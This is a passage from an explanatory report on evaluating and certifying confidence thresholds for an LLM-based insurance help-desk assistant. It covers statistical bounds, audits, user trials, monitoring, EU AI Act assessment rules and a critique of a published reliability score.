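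3. On the other half, count the accepted answers and errors at the strictest threshold, and calculate the upper bound.
4. If the bound is below the limit, move to the next threshold. Stop at the first failure.
5. Use the last threshold that passed. If none did, accept no answers automatically.

Suppose the second half is a simple random sample of 1,430 questions and the limit is 2%:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
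|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | pass |
| 97 | 600 | 3 | .5% | 1.3% | pass |
| 95 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% | pass |
| 90 | 1,200 | 22 | 1.8% | 2.6% | fail |

The company uses 95. At 90, the observed error rate is also below 2%, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a higher true rate.

The fixed order makes repeated testing safe. The procedure can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold in the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the company instead tested every threshold and picked the most lenient one that passed, each test would be another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. Shen allows this but divides the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds, which makes each test stricter.

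### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a related algorithm that limits an average. The company counts how many of *n* graded questions would receive an accepted wrong answer at each threshold. It then chooses the most lenient threshold for which

(accepted wrong answers + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

With 999 questions and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers. The calculation adds 1 to this count in case the threshold also lets through a wrong answer to the next question.

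This limit is a percentage of all questions asked, not just of accepted answers. At 70% coverage, if the model gives accepted but wrong answers to 1% of all questions, 1.4% of accepted answers are wrong. The algorithm needs a measure that never falls as the threshold becomes more lenient. The number of accepted errors meets this requirement, but selective risk can fall, as the earlier example with six answers showed.

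The guarantee is also weaker than that of a certified threshold. It keeps the error rate within the limit only on average over all the samples the company might have drawn, so a threshold set from one particular sample may give an error rate above the limit. Papers do not always distinguish the two guarantees, so a developer should check which one a paper offers. Salem and colleagues, for example, use the name conformal risk control for a method that gives a bound with a stated probability.

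Both algorithms assume that the graded questions and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them would be equally likely, so if someone shuffled the two sets together, nothing about a question would show which set it came from. The assumption would fail if a new product, a revised policy or a flood changed what staff ask.

Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds for models that choose from a list of options, then tested them on changed questions and option lists. The certification permitted a 10% chance that the error rate would exceed 10%, which would allow about three failures in 27 tests even without any change. The error rate exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of the 27 tests when the risk score combined several signals, and in 5 to 15 when it used only the probability of the chosen option. A better signal reduced the number of failures, but no procedure can guarantee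 an error rate for a change that the graded questions did not include.

### When no threshold passes

Shen tested certified selection on eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each stated a confidence with its answers to two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, the school science questions described earlier. He used 200 graded questions per benchmark to choose a threshold and separate questions to test it. With a 20% error limit, only three of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark received a threshold:

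| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without a threshold | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 87.9% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the two ARC cases, the confidence signal made little difference because the models were accurate enough for the system to accept nearly every answer. The threshold cut the error rate substantially only on TruthfulQA, from 21.5% to 14.2%, and the system had to withhold more than half of the answers to do so.

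With a 10% limit, no combination received a threshold, partly because 200 questions are too few. Shen's models used about 20 different confidence values on average. With 20 possible thresholds, a system that accepted all 200 answers could pass with at most 8 errors (4%). Even with only one threshold to test, it could make at most 12.

The procedure can fail to certify a threshold because the sample is too small or because the model's confidence doesn't help identify correct answers. It certified no threshold for Gemma 3 12B on the ARC test questions, even though the model answered 89.2% correctly and accepting every answer would have met the 20% limit. A larger sample might have changed that. Llama 3.2 3B had an accuracy of 41.6% and an AUROC of .468 on TruthfulQA, so its more confident answers were no more likely to be correct, and more data would not help. For such a model, the company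 needs a different confidence signal or a person to check every answer.

### Reporting results by question type

Suppose the company tests its frozen threshold on the sample with extra rare questions, and the totals again come to 10 errors in 1,000 accepted answers:

| Type | Questions | Accepted | Wrong | Selective risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 830 | 640 | 4 | .6% | 1.4% |
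| Exclusions | 400 | 240 | 3 | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Cancellation | 200 | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 6.3% |

The earlier bound of 1.7% does not apply because this sample has a different mix of types from the traffic. When the results are weighted to match the traffic, coverage is 75% and selective risk is 0.7%. For a cautious upper bound on the risk, the company can calculate a 98.3% bound for each of the three types, so that all three hold together with 95% confidence, and then average the bounds, weighting each by its type's share of accepted traffic. The result is about 1.9%, just within the limit.

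The assistant passes overall, but the company has not shown that its cancellation answers are safe. The simplest remedy is to send all cancellation questions to specialists, which would lower coverage by only about one percentage point. Another is to set a separate threshold for each type of question. Salem and colleagues did this for groups of ARC questions, and the error rate stayed within the limit in all 500 trials for two of their three models. Coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points, because each group had fewer graded answers and had to meet a stricter test.

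AUROC and calibration for each type help explain a poor result. A higher threshold can make up for inflated confidence values, but not for an AUROC near .5.

An overall calibration figure can hide a type of question that the model always gets wrong. Dey and colleagues give the example of a model that states 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, but gets the other 20% wrong because it always confuses minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, although anyone who looked at the question type could predict every mistake. Real differences between types are less extreme, but *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* found that models' calibration on medical questions varied between specialties.

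If the company recalibrates the confidence values, it should test the new values on fresh answers before using them. Some corrections cannot work for some models. For example, temperature scaling never moves a confidence from above 50% to below it. In Shen's study, Qwen2.5 0.5B was right on only 22% of TruthfulQA questions, and temperature scaling left it with a calibration error of .28. Platt scaling, which can also shift all the values up or down, reduced the error to .06.

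Dey and colleagues propose a test that works like a bet. The company starts with a stake of 1. After each graded question, the stake grows if the recalibrated confidence had a smaller squared error than the original, and shrinks if it had a larger one. The company adopts the recalibration only if the stake ends at 20 or more. If the recalibration is no better than the original, the company has at most a 5% chance of adopting it.

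### Auditing the accepted answers

Once the assistant is running, specialists see the questions for which it withholds an answer. If the company counts only the errors these specialists find, it learns nothing about the confident errors that reached staff. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that even checking low-confidence answers more often than others can under-represent confident errors.

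The remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted answers and weight each one to represent those that weren't audited. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 questions in four weeks. Specialists review all 3,000 withheld answers and find 900 errors. They also audit a random 5% of the 7,000 accepted answers, or 350, and find 4 errors. Each audited answer represents 20 accepted ones, so the estimate is 80 errors among all accepted answers.

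| | Checked answers, unweighted | Estimate for all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,446 | 9,020 |
| Wrong | 904 | 980 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 90% |
| AUROC of accepting or withholding | .57 | .84 |

Without the weights, the company would conclude that the model was much less accurate than it is and that its confidence was barely useful. Four weeks of audits are not enough to confirm the 2% limit, since 4 errors in 350 audited answers put the upper bound on the error rate at 2.6%. After twelve weeks at the same rate, with 12 errors in 1,050 answers, the bound would be about 1.8%.

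The company can calculate the weights only if it stores the audit probability with each grade. Pinterest does this in a system that decides which images need human review for quality. The system records whether each grade came from the normal review or from an audit, and the probability of the audit (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *PinSieve*). The task differs from question answering, but the bias and the correction are the same.

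A system can also use audits to adjust its threshold as it runs. In the method from *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026), an expert checks every answer below the threshold and a random share of those above it. The threshold goes down slightly after each error below it and up sharply after each error above it. With one choice of settings, the steps are .001 down and .17 up, on a scale from 0 to 1. The steps balance when 10% of all errors go unchecked.

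The method does not assume that future questions resemble past ones, which helps when traffic changes, but its guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With those settings, the share of errors that go unchecked is guaranteed to be within 120 ÷ *E* of the 10% target, where *E* is the expected total number of errors. After four weeks and about 980 errors, that margin is 12 percentage points, and after a year it is about 1 point. The method also controls the share of errors that go unchecked, while the company's limit applies to the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the example, these were about 8% and 1.1%. The method also assumes that the expert is always right.

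### Testing the assistant with its users

In all these figures, an accepted answer counts as the final result, but an employee still has to read it and decide what to tell the customer. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge a model's answers. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from older models and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, without seeing the model's confidence.

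| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | .751 | .589 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | .746 | .602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | .781 | .592 |

The models' token probabilities contained information that their explanations did not convey. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

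The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" for low values, by selecting responses in which the wording happened to match. Participants' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. The participants knew little about the subjects, and across these experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Insurance staff know more about policies, so they might make better use of a warning.

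People may not use a displayed confidence score as intended. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), one participant said they became very sceptical below 50%, another was comfortable above 40%, and a third relied on the model regardless of its confidence when they had no idea of the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a puzzle experiment, where people who were least sure of their own answer adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who were most sure. New employees may therefore be the least likely to catch the assistant's errors.

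More detailed displays of uncertainty can make matters worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding errors. It also reports that marking uncertainty on the relations between parts of an answer made them check outside sources less often.

The clearest evidence that testing a model alone can mislead comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of medical advice with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant received one or two of ten scenarios. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

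When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the control group. The rate dropped partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message described only part of the problem. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer, which lowered the rate further.

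Neither of two cheaper tests predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while their users scored below 20%. Language models playing patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results. The three models date from 2024, and the trial measured accuracy rather than AUROC, so the size of the gap may not apply to a current system. An insurance employee could make the same kind of omission, such as not mentioning that a customer has an older version of the policy.

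The company should therefore run its own trial. It would randomly assign staff to handle realistic cases with either the assistant or their existing methods, then grade what they would tell the customer. Harmful errors will be rare among accepted answers, so the company can plant some. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that put plausible false information into a model's responses and measured how much of it appeared in people's finished work. The company should also count how often staff reject correct answers, since a warning that makes them distrust everything would also reduce the number of planted errors they pass on.

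The evaluation would also have to test the specialists who handle withheld questions. If 300 of every 1,000 questions go to them with a draft answer, 90 of those drafts might be wrong. If the specialists miss a tenth of the wrong drafts, 9 errors remain, which is more than the 7 among the 700 accepted answers at a 1% error rate. The threshold may also affect how well the specialists work, because it determines which cases they see. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports that participants were less accurate on whichever kind of case was most common in their queue, but describes the evidence as not conclusive.

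### Silent trial and monitoring

Before staff see any answers, the company can run the assistant silently on live questions while specialists continue to answer them. This shows whether retrieval and parsing work with real traffic, whether coverage matches the test and whether answers arrive quickly enough. Pinterest ran its image system this way for three weeks, alongside the old one, before switching over. A silent trial cannot show how staff will react to the answers, or whether they will phrase questions differently when they type them to an assistant. The next step is therefore a small release with a high audit rate.

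After the release, the company monitors coverage, missing confidence values and the mix of question types every week, none of which requires grading. Suppose 500 recent questions include 400 routine ones, 80 on exclusions and 20 on cancellation, when the usual mix would give 450, 40 and 10. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

50² ÷ 450 + 40² ÷ 40 + 10² ÷ 10 = 55.6

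Random variation would produce a value above 6 only 5% of the time, so the mix has almost certainly changed. Because the company repeats the test every week, it should set a higher alarm level to avoid frequent false alarms. Saeed and colleagues applied a similar test to the options their models chose. Of the changes in the mix that were missed by monitors based on confidence or on the model's internal representation of the text, the test detected 95% to 99%.

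A change in the mix is only one possible problem. The model could become less accurate on cancellation questions while their number stayed the same, and only graded audits would show that. The company should decide in advance which events require a new test:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or retrieval software | Choose and test the threshold again |
| New parser | Run it on stored responses and retest if any answers or confidence values change |
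| Revised policy documents | Update the answer key and retest the affected questions |
| Change in the mix of questions | Reweight the results and grade more of the types that have grown |
| Audit results no longer support the error limit | Raise the threshold or send every answer to a specialist until a new test passes |

The company can save its test questions and run them through each new version, so specialists only have to grade the answers that have changed. But if it keeps using the same questions to choose between versions, it will gradually favour versions that happen to do well on them. The company should replace some of the old questions with newly audited ones before each final test.

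### The cost for a small organisation

The test would need to be local and repeated because each organisation has its own documents, users and mix of questions, and all of them change. The Epic sepsis model, for example, had a much lower AUROC at the University of Michigan than its developer had reported. A supplier's test also cannot include an insurer's latest policy wording or its staff's habits.

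Grading is probably the largest expense. If two specialists each spend five minutes on an answer, 1,430 answers take about 240 hours, and grading the answers used to choose the threshold takes additional time. A large insurer can afford this for each major change. A broker whose staff ask 20 questions a day would need more than three months just to collect the questions, and the provider might replace the model in that time.

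A small organisation can make a weaker claim with less data. To support a claim that the error rate is below 5%, it could test 200 accepted answers and allow up to 4 errors. At 70% coverage, this takes about 286 questions and 48 hours of grading. A system with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 95% of the time. Several brokers that use the same product could share graded questions to choose a threshold, but each would still have to test the threshold on its own questions.

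If an error rate of 5% is too high, the broker can have a specialist read every answer before anyone uses it. This saves less time, but the specialist also grades each answer, which gives the broker the evidence it needs. Once there are enough grades to support the limit, the broker can start accepting answers to routine questions automatically and keep reviewing the rest.

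## What does a certification assert that a screen does not?

A broker that cannot afford its own test might look for an assistant that comes with a certificate. The certificate's value depends on what the certifier examined, against which requirements and for what use. A benchmark screen specifies little of this, because it only helps a developer decide which models to examine further.

### The formal terms

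Certifiers take their terms from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, which the Slovenian standards body SIST (2020) publishes in an identical edition. The last four terms in this table follow the standard, and the first two keep the meanings used so far.

| Term | Meaning | In the insurance example |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A cheap test for choosing which candidates to examine further | Comparing a dozen models' AUROCs on MMLU |
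| Evaluation | Measurement of a complete system in one use | Grading the assistant's answers to 1,430 staff questions |
| Audit | Gathering information about an object and judging it objectively against requirements set in advance | Checking whether the insurer followed its own sampling and grading rules |
| Conformity assessment | Demonstration that an object meets specified requirements | Showing that the assistant stays within the 2% error limit |
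| Attestation | Issue of a statement that the object meets the requirements, after a review of the evidence and a decision | A signed statement that the assistant stays within the limit |
| Certification | Attestation by a third party | The same statement from an independent body |

The object of an assessment can be a product, a system, an organisation or a claim. For claims, the standard separates verification, which concerns results already obtained, from validation, which concerns an intended future use. An outside body could use Cacioli's data to verify the claim "Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUROC of .806 on 1,500 MMLU questions". The claim "Its confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones at our help desk" needs validation, and most of the evidence for it must come from outside the MMLU data.

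To count as certification, a statement must also come from a third party, which is independent of the object's provider and has no interest in using the object. A first party provides the object, and its statement of conformity is called a declaration. Work by a consultant whom the developer hires and controls is still first-party. A second party has an interest in using the object, and its statement of conformity has no special name. An insurer that tests a supplier's assistant before buying it is a second party, so its evaluation is not a certification, however thorough it is. A regulator that acts for consumers is also a second party.

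Cacioli is closer to a third party, since he works independently and without outside funding. He used Anthropic's Claude to help design the atlas and its analysis, and Anthropic's models had the highest average AUROC of any family in the first version. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but a certifier would need a rule for such cases. The larger difference from certification is that Cacioli never stated that any model met a set of requirements for a particular use.

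### A certified bound is not a certificate

Statisticians also use "certified" to mean backed by a mathematical guarantee, such as 95% confidence that the error rate is below a limit. The certified thresholds in the work of Shen and of Saeed and colleagues have this kind of guarantee, and Cacioli uses "Uncertifiable" in the same sense. Anyone with graded answers can calculate such a bound, including the company that sells the system.

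The guarantee depends on assumptions that the calculation cannot check. The upper bound of 1.7% in the insurance example is unreliable if the company dropped some awkward questions from the sample, or if the test was its fourth attempt. A system with a true error rate just above the 2% limit has up to a 5% chance of passing one test. If its provider runs 14 independent tests and reports only the best, the chance that at least one passes rises to as much as 51%. An institution can require applicants to register each test in advance and can record the failures.

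The share of certified systems that are within the limit depends on which systems take the test, so it can fall below 95% even when the confidence level is 95%. Suppose the limit is a 2% error rate and 100 systems are each tested on 1,000 accepted answers. If 80 have a true error rate of 1% and 20 are just above 2%, about 63 of the good systems and at most one of the bad ones pass on average, so about one certificate in 64 is wrong. If instead 20 are good and 80 are bad, about 16 good and up to 4 bad systems pass, and as many as one certificate in five is wrong.

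A certificate does not have to include a statistical bound. If the requirements concern staff training and record keeping, the certificate covers those and gives no error rate.

### The two side by side

| | Benchmark confidence screen | Certification of a system for one use |
|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | A model with one prompt and one parser | An identified version of the complete system |
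| Intended use | None in particular | A written description of the users, questions and exclusions |
| Requirements | A cut-off that the developer chooses | Requirements set by a certification scheme, such as an error limit |
| Evidence | Answers to benchmark questions | Tests on questions from the use, plus records of how the provider ran them |
| Assessor's independence | Optional | Essential |
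| Pass criterion | An AUROC above the cut-off, or a verdict of Valid | A decision that the system meets every requirement |
| Period of validity | None stated | Until an expiry date, or until a change that the scheme lists |
| Monitoring | None | Repeat checks by the certifier, if the scheme requires them |
| Withdrawal | The researcher may publish a correction | The certifier can suspend or cancel the certificate |
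| Accountability | Whoever relies on the result | The certifier answers for its assessment, and the provider for the system |

The right-hand column describes a thorough scheme, and real schemes may omit some of it. A scheme is the set of rules that specifies what is assessed, against which requirements and by what method, so a buyer has to read it to learn what a certificate covers.

Cacioli's correction of the AUROC for GPT-oss-120B shows why it matters that a certificate can be withdrawn. A developer who rejected the model in April 2026 because of the original figure would have learned of the mistake only by rereading the paper. A certifier knows who holds its certificates and can tell them, and its customers, when one is no longer valid.

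### Can a screen at least rule a model out?

A common view is that a screen can rule out a model but cannot show that it will work. This is true if the screen measures something every working system needs, because a model that has it may still fail another requirement.

An adequate AUROC on the deployment's own questions, asked in the deployment's own format, is a necessary condition of this kind for a system with a confidence threshold, but an adequate AUROC on MMLU is not. DeepSeek-R1, for example, failed with the keep-or-withdraw prompt but did well when it gave a confidence from 0 to 100. A useful signal can also fail on a benchmark whose questions are too uniform. Applying a failing result to the deployment therefore requires the same assumptions as applying a passing one.

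No model in Cacioli's results clearly failed under all conditions, though Gemma 3 1B came closest. Its stated confidence on MMLU was not Valid at any of the six cuts Cacioli tried, but the model narrowly passed the keep-or-withdraw screen. The first version of the atlas is inconsistent about this model. According to the methods section, the screen excluded none of the 33 models, but a later section classes Gemma 3 1B as Invalid on MMLU.

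A screen can rule out a combination of a model, a prompt, a set of questions and, for some verdicts, a cut point. Cacioli recommends screening with the format, task and prompt that the signal will be used with. If a developer does this and the model makes enough errors for a precise estimate, a failure is a good reason to abandon that combination. The model may still be worth testing with a different prompt or another confidence signal, so a sensible report of a failed screen would name the conditions, for example "R1, keep-or-withdraw prompt, 452 two-choice questions".

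### Setting the cut-off from the costs of mistakes

A screen can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject a model that would have worked, and it can advance one that will not. Let *p* be the chance that a model with a given screening result would prove usable. Advancing it is the better choice if

*p* > cost of wrongly advancing ÷ (cost of wrongly advancing + cost of wrongly rejecting)

Suppose a usable model would save a company €80,000 and a domain test costs €20,000. Rejecting a usable model loses €60,000, the saving minus the cost of the test. Testing an unusable one wastes €20,000, assuming the test detects the problem. The company should therefore test any model with at least a 25% chance of being usable.

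Now suppose the company uses the same screen as a certification. It skips the domain test and puts every model that passes straight into use, where an unusable one causes €720,000 of damage. Wrongly rejecting a usable model then loses the full €80,000, and the minimum chance of usability needed to pass a model rises to 90%.

The effect on the AUROC cut-off appears in an invented record of 100 screening decisions, 30 of them about usable models:

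| AUROC cut-off | Usable models rejected | Unusable models advanced | Total loss with a domain test | Total loss without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | 1 | 45 | €960,000 | €32,480,000 |
| .70 | 6 | 20 | €760,000 | €14,880,000 |
| .80 | 18 | 3 | €1,140,000 | €3,600,000 |

A cut-off of .70 is the best of the three if a domain test follows. If no domain test follows, .80 is far better than the other two, though three unusable models still pass it.

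How much a wrong rejection harms the company also depends on the alternatives. If eleven other candidates are about as good, the company loses little by dropping one and can use a strict cut-off. If only one model can run on the company's own servers, wrongly rejecting it may end the project. The AUROCs of accurate models are so imprecise that a score of .68 against a cut-off of .70 is a reason to ask more questions before deciding.

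The hard part is estimating *p*, which would require recording the screening results of many models and then finding out which ones worked in use. Until such records exist, a developer has to guess *p*, and a lenient cut-off followed by a real test is safer if the guess is wrong.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, ties the assessment of an AI system to a stated use. Its main requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must specify the intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it chose beforehand to suit that purpose. It must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

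The Act sets no minimum accuracy and requires no particular metric. A provider could declare that its system is right 92% of the time without reporting an AUROC, a calibration error or a selective risk. A buyer who plans to rely on a confidence threshold would have to ask for those separately.

Under the Act as adopted, the provider can often carry out the conformity assessment itself:

| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
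|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. When one is involved, it issues a certificate that lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for products. When the provider assesses its own system, the result is a "declaration", as ISO/IEC 17000 defines the term. The CE mark is the same in both cases, so the mark on a recruitment tool does not show that anyone outside the company has tested it.

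After the sale, the provider must still collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Pan and colleagues point out that such data often include incidents but not how much the system was used. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether three wrong answers in a month came from 300 questions, which would be alarming, or from 300,000, which would be reassuring.

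The EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same dates in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The legal framework for standards and assessment procedures already applies, and has since August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*.

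The lawmakers justified the delay partly on the grounds that the official standards were late. But they chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A system released in November 2027 could therefore run for years without an assessment.

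Many uses of a confidence threshold will fall outside the high-risk rules. The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but the assistant in the earlier example answers staff questions about what a home policy covers. It would probably not be high-risk, so the insurer would have to decide for itself how much testing to do.

### Certifying the organisation

An AI supplier may advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for reviewing and improving its work. An independent certifier audits these arrangements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, as its public guide *Conformity assessment* explains.

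Such an audit can be useful to a buyer, because an organisation with good procedures is more likely to notice that a parser has started filling in missing confidence values, or that a supplier has replaced a model. But the certificate covers the organisation, and the standard sets no minimum AUROC or maximum error rate. An insurer that manages its AI work as the standard requires could hold a valid certificate while its assistant gives wrong answers to 5% of accepted questions.

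Neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 has a specific test for confidence signals, but the formal vocabulary of certification would allow one because it lets a claim be certified. For example, a provider might claim that version 3.2 of an assistant, with a threshold of 95, keeps harmful errors below 2% of accepted answers to staff questions about home policies. A scheme for certifying such claims would have to specify how to sample the questions, who grades the answers, how many retests a provider may have and which changes end the certificate. Without these details, certifying "the model's confidence" would give a buyer little more than a benchmark score.

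### A score that promises minimal supervision

Some researchers draw deployment conclusions from benchmark results without any such scheme. Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose a Composite Reliability Score (CRS) and describe a score of .8 or more as high reliability, "suitable for deployment with minimal supervision". Scores from .6 to .8 mean use with human oversight, and lower ones mean that the model is unsuitable where safety is critical. The CRS is the average of three components:

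- calibration, *C* = 1 − (the model's expected calibration error ÷ the largest error among the models compared)
- robustness, *R* = the share of its accuracy that the model keeps when the questions contain typing errors, paraphrases or substituted words
- uncertainty, *U* = (AUROC − .5) ÷ .5

Salla and colleagues tested ten open models on five public sets of questions. Only one, Mistral-8x22B, reached the top tier, with a score of .81. That score does not follow from the paper's own formulas and results:

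| Component | Printed value | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | .91 | .50, or .60 after the best correction |
| Robustness | .78 | .78 (taken as printed) |
| Uncertainty | .73 | .76 |
| CRS | .81 | .68, or .71 after the best correction |

The calibration value of .50 comes from the model's error of .031 and the largest error, .062. Even with perfect robustness, the corrected figures would give a CRS of only .79. The researchers may have scaled the calibration errors in a way they do not describe. Three of the lower printed totals are also wrong, because they do not equal the average of their components. The paper gives Mistral-7B a CRS of .63, but its components average .58, which would move it into the lowest tier.

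Even with correct arithmetic, a model's calibration component would depend on the worst model in the comparison. If Salla and colleagues had added an eleventh model with an error of .124, Mistral-8x22B's calibration value would have risen from .50 to .75 and its CRS by .08, without any change to the model. A certification requirement must not depend on which other models are compared, because a provider could then pass by choosing weaker competitors.

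Averaging also allows a high score on one component to offset a low score on another, and the formula leaves out accuracy. Suppose a model is right only 30% of the time but has perfect calibration and robustness and an AUROC of .70. Its CRS would be (1 + 1 + .40) ÷ 3, or .80, which would qualify it for minimal supervision.

The uncertainty component describes a system that most companies would not run. For every model, the better signal came from measuring how much predictions varied across an ensemble of three copies trained with different random seeds. A company that downloads a single copy does not have this signal. The paper also lists DeepSeek R1 at 27 billion parameters, but the model DeepSeek released under that name has 671 billion, so readers cannot be sure which model the researchers tested.

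To support the phrase "minimal supervision", researchers would first have to define it, perhaps as a person checking 5% of accepted answers. They would then need an error limit for each intended use and measured error rates for many deployed systems, some scoring above .8 and some below. The cut-off would be justified if systems above it usually stayed within their limits and those below it usually did not. Salla and colleagues report no deployment data, and one model above .8 could not establish where the cut-off belongs. A single cut-off is also unlikely to suit both support tickets and patient records. The researchers call their weights and scaling heuristic, but the ranking can still help someone choose which of the ten models to examine first.

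### The limits of certificates

Certification costs money before it prevents any errors. The trade news article *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. The figure is second-hand and covers compliance in general, which often involves no outside certifier. But even €23,850 would be a serious expense for the broker whose staff ask 20 questions a day.

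Standards also take years to write, as the delay to the AI Act shows. A standard that required providers to report expected calibration error could remain in force long after researchers found better measures. A scheme can reduce this problem by specifying the result, such as an error limit for a particular use, and leaving the method open. The certifier's judgement then matters more.

A notified body's certificate can last four years, and an insurer that updates its model twice a year would go through eight versions in that time. If every update had to go through a full assessment, companies might put off useful corrections to keep their certificates, but if updates were unrestricted, the certificate would soon describe a system no longer in use. A practical certification scheme would allow small changes after a fixed set of repeat tests and require the full assessment only for larger ones.

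The most serious risk is that seeing a certificate leads people to check less. A broker's staff may not know whether the supplier's certificate covers the assistant's answers or the supplier's management procedures, and both can appear on the same web page. Under ISO/IEC 17000, a statement of conformity is not by itself a legal guarantee. The company that uses the system may still have to answer for its mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Pan and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares.

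A company that cannot get a suitable certificate can still write what reliability engineers call a reliability case, a documented argument that sets out the operating conditions, measurements, test evidence and events that would require new tests. It is a first-party statement, so readers have to trust the company or check its data. A broker could still learn more about the assistant's errors from it than from an independent certificate with a vague scope.
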